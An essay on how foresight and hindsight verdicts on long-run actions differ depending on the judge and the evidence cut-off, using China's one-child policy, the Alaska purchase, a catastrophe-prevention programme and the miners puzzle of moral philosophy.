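# Judging long-run actions in foresight and in hindsight: who judges, and when

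## What is judged, by whom and when

A long-run action is one whose value depends mostly on effects that come decades or more after someone takes it. Examples include population policies, purchases of territory and programmes against rare catastrophes. The judge of a long-run action is the person, group or system whose verdict counts as the right answer about it. People who judge ordinary actions can usually wait for the results, but most of the effects of a long-run action are still to come when decision-makers have to choose, and many may be still to come when the first critics write. The verdict therefore depends a great deal on who gives it and when.

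China's one-child policy has drawn very different verdicts in less than fifty years. In 1979 a group of missile scientists, including Song Jian, applied control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a target, to the country's population. Their projections overrode the more cautious views of social scientists and persuaded the leadership, according to *From Birth Control to Pronatalism* (Guo, Yi and Zhang, 2026). Song and an economist warned of 4.26 billion Chinese by 2080, according to Free Malaysia Today's *The end of China’s one-child policy, 10 years later* (2026), so the government was acting on a century-long forecast. The Communist Party announced the limit in an open letter of 25 September 1980. *The End of China’s One-Child Policy* (Wang, Gu and Cai, 2016) explains that its designers meant it as a temporary measure to slow population growth in an economy short of capital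 and consumer goods. An early verdict from abroad was favourable. *Award laureates*, published by the United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA), lists Qian Xinzhong, the head of China's family planning, among the 1983 winners, alongside Indira Gandhi. The government loosened the limit in 2013, allowed all couples two children from 2016 and three from 2021, and in 2025 began to pay parents a yearly subsidy for each small child. Births that year were still below 8 million. The scholar Wang Feng has called the policy China's worst mistake, worse than the Great Leap Forward and its famine, and ChinaFile's *‘China’s Worst Policy Mistake’?* reports his view with approval. Peng Peiyun, who ran the family planning commission from 1988 to 1998, had come to say by the 2010s that the government should ease the policy. When she died in December 2025, state media praised her and users of the microblog Weibo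 denounced the policy, according to Dawn's *China’s one-child policy czar Peng Peiyun dies* (2025).

These verdicts concern more than one action. Wang, Cai and Gu (2013), in *Population, Policy, and Politics*, separate the puzzle of why China adopted the policy from that of why China kept it longer than its creators anticipated. Different people, with different evidence, decided to launch the limit in 1980, to tie officials' promotion to birth targets in 1991 and to keep the limit in 2000. When Guo and colleagues conclude that "in retrospect" the change of course came more than ten years late, they are criticizing the 2000 decision. Someone could agree with them and still defend the 1980 decision. A judge therefore needs to know which decision is being judged and what the alternative was.

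### How judges differ

Two judges comparing the same action with the same alternative can still differ in their knowledge of the facts, their ability to reason, their values, the date on which they judge, and the date after which they receive no evidence.

To say what an action achieved, a judge must know both what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the decision-makers had chosen another option. Chinese officials long credited the one-child policy with preventing 400 million births. Martin Whyte and his co-authors reject the figure in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (2015). They argue that as much as three-quarters of the fall in fertility since 1970 came before the policy began, under an earlier campaign that was already coercive, and they attribute most of the later fall to economic development. Guo and colleagues agree about the timing,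 noting that fertility dropped from about six children per woman in 1970 to fewer than three in 1978. But they also cite an estimate that a 1990s rule, which barred local officials from promotion if they missed their birth targets, explains close to half of that decade's decline. Demographers have had more than forty years to study the public birth figures, but they still disagree about what fertility would have been without the policy, which no census can measure.

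A judge's ability to reason matters separately from the evidence, because two judges can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. China's 2000 census gave a fertility rate of only 1.22 children per woman, according to Free Malaysia Today. Officials attributed the low figure to parents hiding unauthorised births and kept to an estimate of about 1.8. In 2004 the demographer Zhigang Guo used the same census to conclude that the rate had fallen below 1.5 by the late 1990s. Most of his colleagues disagreed, but later estimates from the 2020 census supported his conclusion, according to Guo and colleagues. A judge limited to what China knew in 2004 could therefore have reached the right answer, as Guo did. Political pressure also played a part, since a rate as low as 1.2 would have left the family planning commission with little to do, and a judge who lacks independence can reason as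 badly as one who lacks intelligence.

People who agree on the facts can still judge a policy differently because they hold different values. Free Malaysia Today reports that during Peng's ten years in office, 110 million women received intrauterine devices, 41 million underwent sterilisation and 110 million had abortions, often under coercion. One judge may count only the size of the population and the growth of the economy, while another also counts what officials did to these women. They could disagree in this way without waiting for the policy's long-run effects. *Challenging Myths About China’s One-Child Policy* records a high point in sterilisations and abortions in 1983, the year Qian received his award. The policy's reputation has changed partly because of effects that nobody could see then, such as the failure of births to recover, but much of the coercion was already happening.

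### The date of the sitting and the date of the evidence

The sitting date is when a judge gives its verdict. The information cut-off is the latest date from which the judge may use evidence. These are separate choices, though they are easily confused because most people who judge the past use everything they know about it. A judge sitting in 2126 to consider an action of 2026 can use the archives of 2026 and nothing later, evidence up to 2076, or the whole century's record. The only restriction is that no judge within history can use evidence from after its sitting date.

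A foresight (*ex ante*) verdict uses only information that was available when the decision-makers acted, while a hindsight (*ex post*) verdict also uses what happened afterwards. The type of verdict depends on the information used, whenever the verdict is given. For a decision made in 2026, a judge in 2126 who reads only the archives of 2026 gives a foresight verdict, and the same judge could give a hindsight verdict by also reading later records. Thorstad's *The scope of longtermism* draws a similar line between the value that options have from an *ex ante* perspective and the value that they "will in fact produce". This *ex post* value covers all consequences, including those after 2126, so even a hindsight verdict given that year is based on only part of it.

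The purchase of Alaska shows why the cut-off matters. In 1867 William Seward, the American secretary of state, agreed to pay Russia $7.2 million for the territory. Council on Foreign Relations' *Remembering the Alaska Purchase* calls the decision a "stroke of genius", since gold and then oil repaid the price many times over, and historians of American foreign relations ranked it the twenty-sixth best decision in that field. Prospectors made the gold discoveries only in the late 1890s, so someone judging today with a cut-off of 1867 must leave out the gold and the oil and ask whether the purchase was sound given what Seward could know. People who do use the later record can still disagree. The economist David Barker, in Newswise's *Researcher’s analysis shows buying Alaska no sweet deal for American taxpayers*, grants that Alaska has sent the federal government more money than it cost. He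 still counts the purchase as a financial loss because, he argues, the United States could have had the same economic benefits without owning the territory. Both he and the purchase's admirers use hindsight, but they disagree about what would have happened without the purchase and about what to count.

Setting a cut-off date for evidence is easier than keeping to it, because later accounts shape what people believe about the period. Most Americans now learn that the public of 1867 mocked the Alaska purchase as "Seward's Folly". Newspapers did make the joke, but the belief that it was the country's real response comes from an 1885 history, according to Anchorage Daily News (2025), and textbooks then copied the claim from one another for generations. The Senate had approved the treaty by 37 votes to 2, as Library of Congress' *Seward’s Folly* records, though the House delayed the money for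 more than a year.

AI forecasters have a similar difficulty. Developers often backtest them by asking what they would have forecast on questions whose answers are already known. A model may have seen the answer in its training data, or may find traces of it in the documents it consults. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of eleven analyses, notes that most claims of parity with the best human forecasters rest on backtests, and that nobody has reliably reproduced those results on large sets of questions that were still open. Such leakage is only one of several possible reasons, but anyone who proposes to limit a judge in 2126 to the evidence of 2026 should expect to have to check that the limit worked.

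### Ground truth and the three judges

Ground truth is the verdict against which people check any estimate of an action's value. When a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, the next day's weather is the ground truth for scoring that estimate. Long-run actions can't be checked this way because their outcomes are too far in the future. *The Learning Trap*, an essay on simulated decision-makers, discusses a similar objection, that calling some decisions better than others presupposes a standard of "better", and that nobody ever observes consequences on a cosmic scale. In a simulation, the programmer supplies the standard by writing a function that gives every outcome a value, but in the real world someone has to choose which judge's verdict will count.

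Choosing the judge is a different task from working out what that judge would say. A government might settle on a definition of the right answer and still have only a poor guess at what the answer is. Improving that guess does not change the right answer, but changing the judge may, even if nobody has learned anything new about the action. The literature offers three main candidates for the judge, and the choice among them depends on what the verdict is for, including which sense of "ought" is meant in asking what somebody ought to have done.

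An oracle is an imagined judge that knows everything that happens and everything that would have happened under each alternative. It would know how many children Chinese parents would have had without the one-child policy, and what would have become of those children and their descendants. It needs neither probabilities nor a cut-off. People can only estimate its verdict.

An idealised team is an imagined judge that could exist in principle, such as thousands of able people with centuries to study one decision. It would reason far better than any real committee and could work under any cut-off the organisers chose, but it would still lack many facts. On a hard question, it might well give a probability or conclude that the evidence does not settle the matter.

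A future AI judge is an AI system, specified by a date or a capability test, that will later score a present action. Unlike an oracle, it may one day exist, and people could then compare its verdict with the estimates they made beforehand. What it will know, how well it will reason and what it will value are uncertain. Current AI systems already do related work on a small scale. Foresight Institute's *Ozzie Gooen* describes a 2026 project at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute on using language models to evaluate strategy documents about the long-term future.

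### A programme against a catastrophe

Many long-run actions accept a modest, certain loss now to make a large, unlikely loss a little less likely. The usual way to judge such an action in foresight is by its expected value, the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities. Thorstad discusses the Space Guard Survey, in which the United States spent $70 million to map about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre. An asteroid of that size hits the Earth about once in 6,000 centuries. He supposes a one-in-a-million chance that an undetected strike in the next century would end humanity, and uses a low estimate of 10<sup>13</sup> future lives lost to extinction. From this he derives a cost of about $7 for each expected future life.

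His stated inputs give a different result. Multiplying 10<sup>13</sup> by 1/6,000 and by 1/1,000,000 yields about 1,700 expected lives, at roughly $42,000 each; the $7 figure results only if one leaves out the 1/6,000. By his account, ordinary charitable programmes can save a life for several thousand dollars, so on the low estimate of future lives the survey is less cost-effective than they are, contrary to his conclusion. With a hundred times as many future lives, the survey would cost about $420 per life and again be more cost-effective, and the estimates he cites run up to 10<sup>55</sup>. Someone can thus get an expected value wrong by mishandling numbers available from the start, regardless of later events.

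An invented programme with rounder numbers makes the differences between judges easier to follow. A government considers it in 2026, and the danger lies between then and 2126. All costs and losses are in the same units of value.

- The programme costs 1 unit, which the government pays in any event.
- Without the programme, a catastrophe that would cost 1,000 units has a 10% chance of happening during the century.
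- There is a 50% chance that the programme works, in which case it cuts the risk from 10% to 9%.
- There is a 50% chance that it does nothing. It never causes harm.

Without the programme the expected loss is 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 units. If the programme works, the expected loss falls to 0.09 × 1,000 = 90 units, a saving of 10. Since it works only half the time, the expected saving is 5 units, from which the government must subtract the cost:

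0.5 × 0.01 × 1,000 − 1 = +4

On the evidence of 2026, the programme has an expected value of +4 units.

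## Deciding what the verdict is for

The government can use the figure of +4 in 2026 to decide whether to pay for the programme. Other people may want a verdict on the same decision for other purposes. A historian in 2126 may ask whether the ministers acted responsibly. A foundation may want to reward whoever prevented a catastrophe, and planners who face a new danger may want to know whether such programmes are worth copying. All of them could ask "Did the government do the right thing?", but they can't all use the same evidence.

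Ministers making the choice can use only the evidence they have or can get in time. Getting more may be worth the cost. If a test could show beforehand whether the programme works, the government would buy it only if it does, and the expected value would rise from 4 units to 0.5 × (10 − 1) = 4.5. The government should therefore be willing to pay up to half a unit for the test.

A historian assessing the ministers should leave out how things turned out, but can use later evidence about what the ministers knew and wanted. Smith, in *Subjective Rightness*, imagines security guards in a skyscraper hit by an aeroplane. Tom reasonably believes that the lifts will fail, so he sends the office workers down the stairs. They all die when the building collapses, although the lifts would have carried them out in time. Joan believes the same about the lifts and sends her ex-husband's colleagues into them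 out of spite, and they all escape. Anyone judging the guards by results would prefer Joan. To judge them fairly, an investigator has to know what each believed. If Joan confessed in a diary a year later, an investigator who excluded all evidence from after her decision would be wrong to leave out the diary.

In *Objective Morality, Subjective Morality and the Explanatory Question*, Dorsey (2012) quotes a passage in which David Hume made a similar allowance for John Hambden, one of the instigators of the English Civil War. Hume called the attempt to abolish royal power very blameable, because it risked a civil war that endangered liberty more than the king did. But he judged the men less harshly, since these dangers had been harder to see at the time.

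Someone who pays for results needs to know what would have happened otherwise, as well as what did happen, to avoid paying for the prevention of a catastrophe that would not have occurred anyway. People who want to learn for next time can use everything they now know, including what was discovered after the action. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, imagines a doctor who discovers, after treating a patient, that blood type determines which of two drugs is the cure. The doctor can say that prescribing drug B would have been right, and use that knowledge with the next patient, without admitting to having treated the first one badly.

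### A safe choice that is certainly not the best

The doctor, Jill, comes from a 1991 example by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Her patient has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. Jackson gives no values, but suppose a complete cure is worth 10 units, relief 6, no change 0 and death −1,000, and drug A has a 90% chance of working. Then drug A has an expected value of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, while B and C each have 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −495. Jackson concludes that Jill ought to prescribe A, although she knows one of the other drugs would be better.

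*What We Together Do* (Parfit 1988) presents a similar case about miners, which Parfit credits to Donald Regan. In the version that *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010) made well known, flood water threatens ten miners who are either all in shaft A or all in shaft B. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block the right one, they save all ten, and if they block the wrong one, all ten drown. If they block neither, only the lowest miner drowns. Parfit assumes that the two locations are equally likely, so blocking a shaft saves five miners on average, while blocking neither saves nine for certain. Blocking shaft A would save more miners on average than blocking neither only if the probability that they are there exceeded 90%.

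Objectivists hold that people ought to do whatever is best given all the facts, known and unknown. In this objective sense of "ought", the rescuers ought to block whichever shaft the miners are in. In the evidence-relative sense, they ought to do what is best in light of their evidence, which is to block neither. Philosophers also call this second sense prospective or subjective, though Mason reserves "subjective" for views that depend on what the person actually believes. Parfit defines the evidence-relative sense by what the person has reason to believe, so a minister can't justify a decision with an unreasonable belief.

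The main argument for the evidence-relative view is that nobody can act on facts they don't have. Objectivists such as G. E. Moore replied that people may be justified in thinking an act right if it is probably the best one. That reply does not help the rescuers. They know that blocking neither shaft is not the best option, so if they tried to maximise their chance of doing the best thing, they would block one and gamble ten lives on a guess. Kolodny and MacFarlane add the case of a driver at a blind country junction. There is very probably no car coming, so speeding through is very probably best in light of all the facts, but the driver still ought to slow down. A ranking of the outcomes leaves out how much worse a collision is than a short delay. If the hazard were a mud puddle, the ranking and the probabilities could be the same, yet the driver could reasonably speed through. Ministers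 considering the programme also need to know the size of the possible loss, not only its probability.

Some objectivists are not persuaded by such cases. Fred Feldman discussed one with the same structure as Jackson's and insisted that the doctor ought to give the drug that would in fact be best. Mason points out that the example alone can't refute someone who accepts that conclusion. Graham's *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* (2021) also defends objectivism, though tentatively. Graham answers the miners case by saying that wrongs come in degrees. On his view, blocking neither shaft is a minor wrong, which a conscientious rescuer commits to avoid risking a much graver one.

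Graham's rescuers therefore do exactly what his opponents recommend. In *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suspects that the two sides have little left to argue about. Both can agree that a conscientious person cares about how things actually turn out and should choose by the evidence. He thinks it would be clearer to say how much better some outcomes are than others than to speak of minor and grave wrongs. His argument is persuasive on the practical question, but the disagreement still affects the written verdict, because an objectivist historian could record that a minister acted wrongly while approving of everything the minister did.

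Many philosophers accept both senses of "ought" but use them for different purposes. Parfit calls objective rightness a moral theory's ideal but says that it has little practical importance, because people deciding what to do or whom to blame should go by the evidence. He accepts that Hitler's parents acted wrongly, in the objective sense, when they had a child. By this he means only that having the child would have been wrong if they had known the consequences, not that they were to blame. Dorsey gives the objective sense a larger role. He imagines that a court convicts a man of murder on strong evidence, and that years later another man confesses to having framed him. Most people would say that the court decided properly on the evidence but did the wrong thing.

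They would be less likely to say this about the miners. *The Case of the Miners* (Andrić 2013) contrasts that case with Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother while doing his best to avoid both. Once Oedipus learns the facts, he judges that he acted wrongly. But rescuers who block neither shaft, and then learn that the miners were in shaft A, still think they did the right thing. Andrić argues that if they had blocked shaft A on a guess and saved all ten, they would deserve blame for the risk.

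Andrić leaves this difference unexplained. Perhaps Oedipus and the court didn't realise their evidence was misleading, whereas the rescuers knew what information they lacked and allowed for it. If so, hindsight should change people's verdicts most when the decision-makers were confident and mistaken. The Chinese planners who trusted their population forecast resemble the court, while the ministers in the invented example resemble the rescuers because they have already allowed for a 50% chance that the programme does nothing.

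Allowing several senses of "ought" also raises the question of how many there are. *Do the Right Thing* (Mason 2017) describes a case by Holly Smith in which someone knows that one of two options is the best on the evidence and the other is terrible, but can't work out which is which. The sensible choice is a third, acceptable option, although the person knows it is not the best on the evidence. A minister with good data and no time to analyse them could be in this position. Someone assessing the minister must then decide whether to judge the choice by what the data supported or by what the minister could have worked out by the deadline.

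### Advice from someone who knows more

Kolodny and MacFarlane argue that neither the evidence-relative view nor the appeal to several senses can account for advice. Suppose a rescuer says she ought to leave both shafts open, and an adviser who knows where the miners are replies, "No, you ought to block shaft A." If "ought" refers to the rescuer's evidence, the adviser's statement is false, and he knows it. Yet he is giving good advice. A defender of the evidence-relative view might answer that his words give her new evidence and so become true. But then he and the rescuer are talking about different bodies of evidence, so they have not disagreed, even though he said "No". The answer also fails if she has reason to distrust him, since she then learns nothing about where the miners are.

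Giving the two speakers different senses of "ought" has the same defect, because the adviser's objective "ought" would not contradict the rescuer's evidence-relative one. It also fails to account for advisers who know more than the rescuer but not everything. In another version of the case, the adviser doesn't know where the miners are but understands how the water will flow, so he can see that blocking shaft A will save nine of them wherever they are. Blocking neither shaft, as the rescuers planned, would save all ten miners if they are in A and none if they are in B. Blocking B would do the reverse. The adviser rightly says that the rescuers ought to block A, but this is not the best choice given either all the facts or the rescuers' evidence. His "ought" would need a third sense, and advisers with different partial knowledge would need still more senses.

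A judge in 2126 is in much the same position as these advisers, except that the judge's advice comes too late. The judge will know more than the ministers of 2026 did, but not everything, and may say "they ought to have done otherwise" without meaning that the ministers reasoned badly or that someone who knew everything would agree.

In *Knowledge of Objective ‘Oughts’*, Muñoz and Spencer argue that people should not always follow the objective "ought", even when they know what it requires. They use a new miners puzzle, in which ten of 100 miners die if the rescuer does nothing. Blocking the shaft they are in saves everyone, and blocking the other drowns everyone. The miners are in shaft A, but the rescuer thinks they are equally likely to be in either shaft.

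1. The rescuer knows that, objectively, she ought to block shaft A or she ought to block shaft B.
2. If someone ought to do one thing, and doing it involves doing another, then they ought to do the other thing too. A person who ought to call their aunt ought to call someone.
3. Blocking either shaft involves blocking a shaft. The rescuer therefore knows, with certainty, that she objectively ought to block a shaft.

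She still should not block a shaft, because blocking one at random saves 50 miners on average and doing nothing saves 90. An equally ignorant adviser should not tell her to block one either, although they both know that objectively she ought to.

Some philosophers would reject the second step. In an example by Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate ought to accept an invitation to review a book and write the review. But if he accepts, he will never write it, so perhaps he ought not to accept. Muñoz and Spencer reply that the miners case has no such complication, because anyone who knew all the facts would block the correct shaft. This reply seems right, and the puzzle remains unsolved.

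Muñoz and Spencer compare the choice of which shaft to block with a rescue in which 100 climbers are in one of two caves, and sending snowmobiles will save ten extra lives whichever cave the team visits first. The leader knows she objectively ought to send the snowmobiles, and she should. They improve the result whatever else she decides, whereas blocking a shaft helps only if it is the right one. Muñoz and Spencer conclude that the value of the outcomes should guide people, and that the objective "ought" has no authority of its own. For long-run actions, a true verdict can therefore be dangerous if it is too general. A government that learned only that it ought to back one of two rival programmes, one of them harmful, could do great damage by choosing at random.

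### When the truth of a verdict depends on the assessor

Kolodny and MacFarlane propose a single "ought" whose truth depends on a body of information. They begin from a paradox about miners who are in either shaft A or shaft B. It seems true that if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and that if the miners are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. It appears to follow that the rescuers ought to block A or ought to block B, yet they ought to block neither.

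To solve it, they represent information as a set *i* of every way the world might be, given what is known. A function *d* picks out from *i* the possibilities that are morally best in light of that information. "It ought to be that X" is true relative to *i* if X holds in every possibility in *d*(*i*). When *i* includes both locations, the best possibilities are those in which the rescuers block neither shaft. The words "if the miners are in A" temporarily remove the possibilities in which they are in B, and the best course relative to this smaller set is to block A. Both conditional statements are then true, and so is "we ought to block neither".

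The drawback is that *modus ponens*, the rule for inferring "Q" from "if P, then Q" and "P", no longer always works. Kolodny and MacFarlane reply that it fails elsewhere too. Suppose that if the butler did it, the murder must have happened in the morning, and if the nephew did it, the murder must have happened in the evening. A detective who knows that one of them did it, but not which, can't conclude that either it must have been the morning or it must have been the evening, because for all the detective knows, it might have been either.

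This still leaves open whose information counts. Contextualists say that the setting in which someone speaks determines it. Dowell defends a theory of this kind against Kolodny and MacFarlane in *Contextualist Solutions to Three Puzzles about Practical Conditionals*. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that anyone can correct the speaker, even physicists running an experiment in a neighbouring shaft who overhear the miners. If the speaker's "ought" covered everything that such people might know, she could never tell what she ought to do.

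MacFarlane went further in *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), arguing that the relevant information belongs to the person assessing the claim, who may not be the speaker and may live much later. On his view, a speaker may assert a claim if it is true relative to the information she has at the time. If someone later challenges it and it is false relative to what she knows by then, she must take it back, but this does not mean she was wrong to say it.

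Suppose a minister says in 2026, "We ought to fund the programme." On her information the programme is worth +4 units, so the claim is true as she assesses it. In 2027, after the money has been spent, engineers show that the programme does nothing. It is now worth −1, and she must retract her claim. In 2028 a second team finds a mistake in the engineers' work and shows that the programme does cut the risk. Its expected value is now 10 − 1 = +9, and the original claim is true again. MacFarlane's theory explains why the minister could say in 2027 "I was wrong, we shouldn't have funded it" without admitting to carelessness.

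The theory fits the miners case less well. Under MacFarlane's rule, a rescuer who learns that the miners were in shaft A ought to withdraw her claim that she should have left both shafts open. On Andrić's account, people stand by that claim. A relativist could say that they are defending the rescuer's judgement rather than a claim about what she ought to have done. If so, whether a later judge should retract depends on what the verdict was for.

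On this theory, two judges with different information can give opposite verdicts on the programme, and each can be correct by their own assessment. They could not settle a bet on whether "the government ought to have funded it", but they could settle one on whether funding was the best choice on the evidence of 2026, because that question specifies which information to use. New discoveries about the programme would not change the answer, although someone could still overturn it by finding a mistake in the original reasoning, like the missing factor in Thorstad's calculation for the asteroid survey.

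### Choices that only success can justify

Bernard Williams doubted that the information available beforehand could always settle whether a choice was justified. His essay *Moral Luck* (1976) describes a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to pursue his art on a Pacific island. He can't know whether he has the talent to become a great painter. Williams argues that only success can justify his choice, so he can't justify it at the time. Even if he succeeds, his family may have just as much reason to reproach him.

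Williams rejected the objection that Gauguin could have acted on a reasonable estimate of his talent. He thought no such estimate was available, and asked whether Gauguin was supposed to consult professors of art. He also distinguished between ways of failing. If Gauguin injures himself on the journey and never paints again, he has no success to justify his choice, but nobody has learned that the project was a mistake, whereas if he paints for years and the pictures are bad, the project itself has failed. A judge of long-run actions can make the same distinction between a programme that a war cuts short and one whose design could never have worked.

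Thomas Nagel, replying to Williams in a paper with the same title, treated the problem as one about blame in general. Two drivers are equally careless about their brakes, and a child runs into the road in front of only one of them. Most people blame the driver who kills the child far more than the other, but most also believe that nobody deserves more blame because of something outside their control. Nagel thought both beliefs were hard to give up. He extended the point to people's circumstances. A man who became a Nazi officer might have lived harmlessly if he had emigrated before the regime took power.

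The main reply is that luck changes what other people know about someone, but not what that person deserves. Norvin Richards argued along these lines in *Luck and Desert* (1986). A fatal accident exposes carelessness that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, so people have grounds to condemn one driver and no evidence against the other, although both deserve the same treatment. On this view, the difference in blame should disappear once people know that both drivers were equally careless, but in practice some of it often remains. Defenders can attribute the rest to outcome bias, or to the fact that the driver who killed the child owes the family something that the other driver does not.

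Those who believe that results affect desert can answer that this explains away the judgement in dispute. But Andrić's case of the lucky rescuers supports the reply. Everyone knows what evidence the rescuers had, and all ten miners survive, yet the rescuers still seem to deserve blame for gambling. The same applies to ministers who fund or reject a programme against a catastrophe. A historian with full minutes of their meetings can decide what they deserve without knowing whether the catastrophe came. If the minutes are lost, the outcome is at best a weak clue to how carefully they decided, since careful ministers sometimes fund programmes that fail and careless ones are sometimes lucky.

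## Judging by an oracle that knows everything

People who ask what a decision achieved, rather than how well the decision-makers reasoned, want an oracle's verdict. To score the invented programme, the oracle would have to know the whole history of the world both with and without it, and would need a way of valuing each history. Even if the oracle knew exactly how many births China's one-child policy prevented, someone would still have to decide whether a life that never begins is a loss.

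Philosophers have studied this judge mainly through objective consequentialism, the theory that the right act is the one that in fact has the best consequences. Under that theory, the oracle's verdicts about right and wrong are always correct. Most objections to the theory therefore also apply to using an oracle as the ground truth, though some are weaker there.

### Whether there is anything to know

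Only one of the two histories happens. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, doubts that there is even a fact about what would have happened in the other. Suppose a man can help an old lady across the street or go to the pub, and he helps her. He never went to the pub, so that visit has no consequences. Anyone who compares the two acts must use the consequences the visit would have had.

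Suppose first that some events are matters of chance. If the man had gone to the pub and someone there had tossed a coin, would it have landed heads? Nothing about the world seems to make "heads" the true answer rather than "tails". Hájek holds that both answers are false, while Robert Stalnaker's theory of such statements makes them indeterminate. On either view, neither is true. A single coin toss hardly matters, but the conception of a child is also a matter of chance, because a delay of a few seconds changes which sperm reaches the egg. Going to the pub would have changed who was later born, whom those people met and what children they had, for the rest of history. James Lenman, whose argument comes later in this section, had suggested in passing that talk of such histories might be "metaphysical nonsense on stilts", and that there might be nothing for even God to know.

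Hájek argues that even if the laws of nature left nothing to chance, "if he had gone to the pub" would be too vague to fix a single history for the oracle to know. Arriving 17 milliseconds after a given second might lead to a world of saints, and arriving 18 milliseconds after it to a world of tyrants. Describing the act more exactly raises a different problem, which Hájek calls clumsiness. Even if God told the man which millisecond to choose, the man could not time his arrival so finely. Any option that someone can actually choose is therefore compatible with many histories. Even the man's exact movements would not fix a history, since what follows also depends on the state of everything else in the world.

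The vagueness is easy to see in real policies. "If China had not adopted the one-child policy" could mean that the earlier birth-control campaign continued, or that officials stopped interfering with births altogether. Whoever consults the oracle should say which they mean. But even the most careful description of the alternative will leave out most of the details that distant events depend on.

One of the two main replies to Hájek is to hold everything else as it was. If someone turns down a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads, most people will say that he would have won if he had bet, because they assume that betting would not have changed the toss. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves similarly assumes that, without chance, an act described precisely enough settles the whole course of history. Hájek answers that very little is independent of what people do, since any movement disturbs the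 electromagnetic field around it. Besides, under strict laws of nature the man could have acted differently only if a law had failed or the past had been different, and either could have happened in many ways.

The other reply is that there is always a fact about what would have happened, although nobody can find it out. Hájek calls this view counterfactism and names several distinguished defenders. They can point out that "this coin will land heads" may be true before the toss, even if the toss is pure chance, and ask why "it would have landed heads" should be different. Hájek answers that the prediction comes true when the coin lands heads, but nothing that ever happens makes it true that an untossed coin would have landed heads. The counterfactist has to assume a separate, basic fact for every act that nobody performed. That is a lot to assume, but no observation could show that the assumption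 is wrong.

We can avoid the dispute by asking the oracle for less. We could ask it only about rough, short-term effects, such as whether the old lady would have been happier for the next few minutes, but this is no use for long-run actions, whose value lies decades ahead. Hájek prefers to ask about chances. He proposes that the value of an act is its expected value, calculated from the chances of its possible outcomes if someone performs it. An act that nobody performs can still have such chances. For example, the chance that a fair coin will land heads if the man goes to the pub is one half, whether or not he goes. Portmore, in *Objective and Subjective Consequentialism*, likewise allows that, in a world of chance, an act may have only a probability distribution over possible outcomes.

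Hájek supports the proposal with the case of a psychopath who could connect a doomsday device to a fair coin. It is not true that billions would die if he did, because the coin might land safe side up. An oracle that considers only what would happen therefore has too little basis for condemning him, while one that knows the chances can condemn him outright. Chances are also steadier than outcomes. Nobody can predict where a single ball dropped through rows of pegs will land, but moving the release point left moves the whole heap of balls left. Similarly, the millisecond at which a man enters a pub will hardly affect the chance that a tyrant will be born in the next century.

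But the proposal changes the judge. An oracle that knows only the chances, and not how things would have turned out, can give a different verdict on the programme from one that knows everything.

### Scoring the programme

Suppose for now that the counterfactists are right and the oracle knows both histories. It sorts the possible cases by whether the programme works, whether the catastrophe would happen without it, and whether the catastrophe happens with it.

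| Programme works? | Without the programme | With the programme | Share of cases | Oracle's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | 0.5% | +999 |
| Yes | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | 4.5% | −1 |
| Yes | No catastrophe | No catastrophe | 45% | −1 |
| No | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | 5% | −1 |
| No | No catastrophe | No catastrophe | 45% | −1 |

The programme makes a difference only in the top row. It prevents a loss of 1,000 units there and costs 1, which leaves +999. In the other 99.5% of cases the government has spent a unit for nothing. The average score is

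0.005 × 999 − 0.995 × 1 = +4

The government reached this same figure in 2026. Yet an oracle that could answer only "right" or "wrong" would call the decision wrong 199 times out of 200.

If 1,000 governments facing separate dangers of this kind each funded a programme, together they would spend 1,000 units and prevent five catastrophes on average, saving 5,000 units. The oracle would call about 995 of the programmes mistakes. If the governments therefore stopped funding such programmes, together they would be 4,000 units worse off on average. If the oracle could instead tell them beforehand which five to fund, they would save only the cost of the other 995, or a little under one unit per government.

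Chappell makes the general point in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, which criticizes Lenman's article of the same title. It can be rational to give up a sure thing for a slight chance of something vastly better, he writes, even though the outcome will then almost certainly be worse. Like the rescuers who leave both mineshafts open, people who follow expected value are not trying to maximise their chance of doing what the oracle would call best.

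The oracle can also approve of a foolish choice. In Portmore's example, a die lies under a cup with its six facing up. A player who can't see it may pay $6 to have the cup lifted, and receives $12 if the die shows a six. On the player's evidence, the expected payout is a sixth of $12, or $2, so the player should refuse. The oracle, which knows about the six, says the player ought to pay. Hájek's doubts do not apply here, because the die has already landed, so there is a fact for the oracle to know.

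### Why the scores agree and the verdicts do not

It is no accident that the oracle's average score matches the government's estimate. Let V be the value of funding the programme minus the value of not funding it. E[V | less information] is then the expected value on the evidence of 2026, and E[V | more information] is the expected value for a judge who has that evidence and some more besides. The ministers don't know what score the better-informed judge will give, but they can work out what it will be on average:

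E[E[V | more information] | less information] = E[V | less information]

Mathematicians call this the law of iterated expectations. It holds because extra information only sorts the possibilities into groups. Averaging all the possibilities at once gives the same result as averaging within each group and then averaging the groups, weighted by their probabilities, since each possibility has the same overall weight in both calculations.

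A judge who learns only whether the programme works, for example, sorts the five rows of the table into two groups. If it works, 1% of cases score +999 and 99% score −1, so the judge gives it +9. If it doesn't, the judge gives it −1. Each result has a probability of one half, so the average score is +4. An oracle of Hájek's kind would give the same two scores if the programme's success were already a fact about its design but the catastrophe were a matter of chance.

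| Judge | Possible scores | Average score | How often the judge approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers with the evidence of 2026 | +4 | +4 | 100% |
| Judge who also learns whether the programme works | +9 or −1 | +4 | 50% |
| Oracle that knows both histories | +999 or −1 | +4 | 0.5% |

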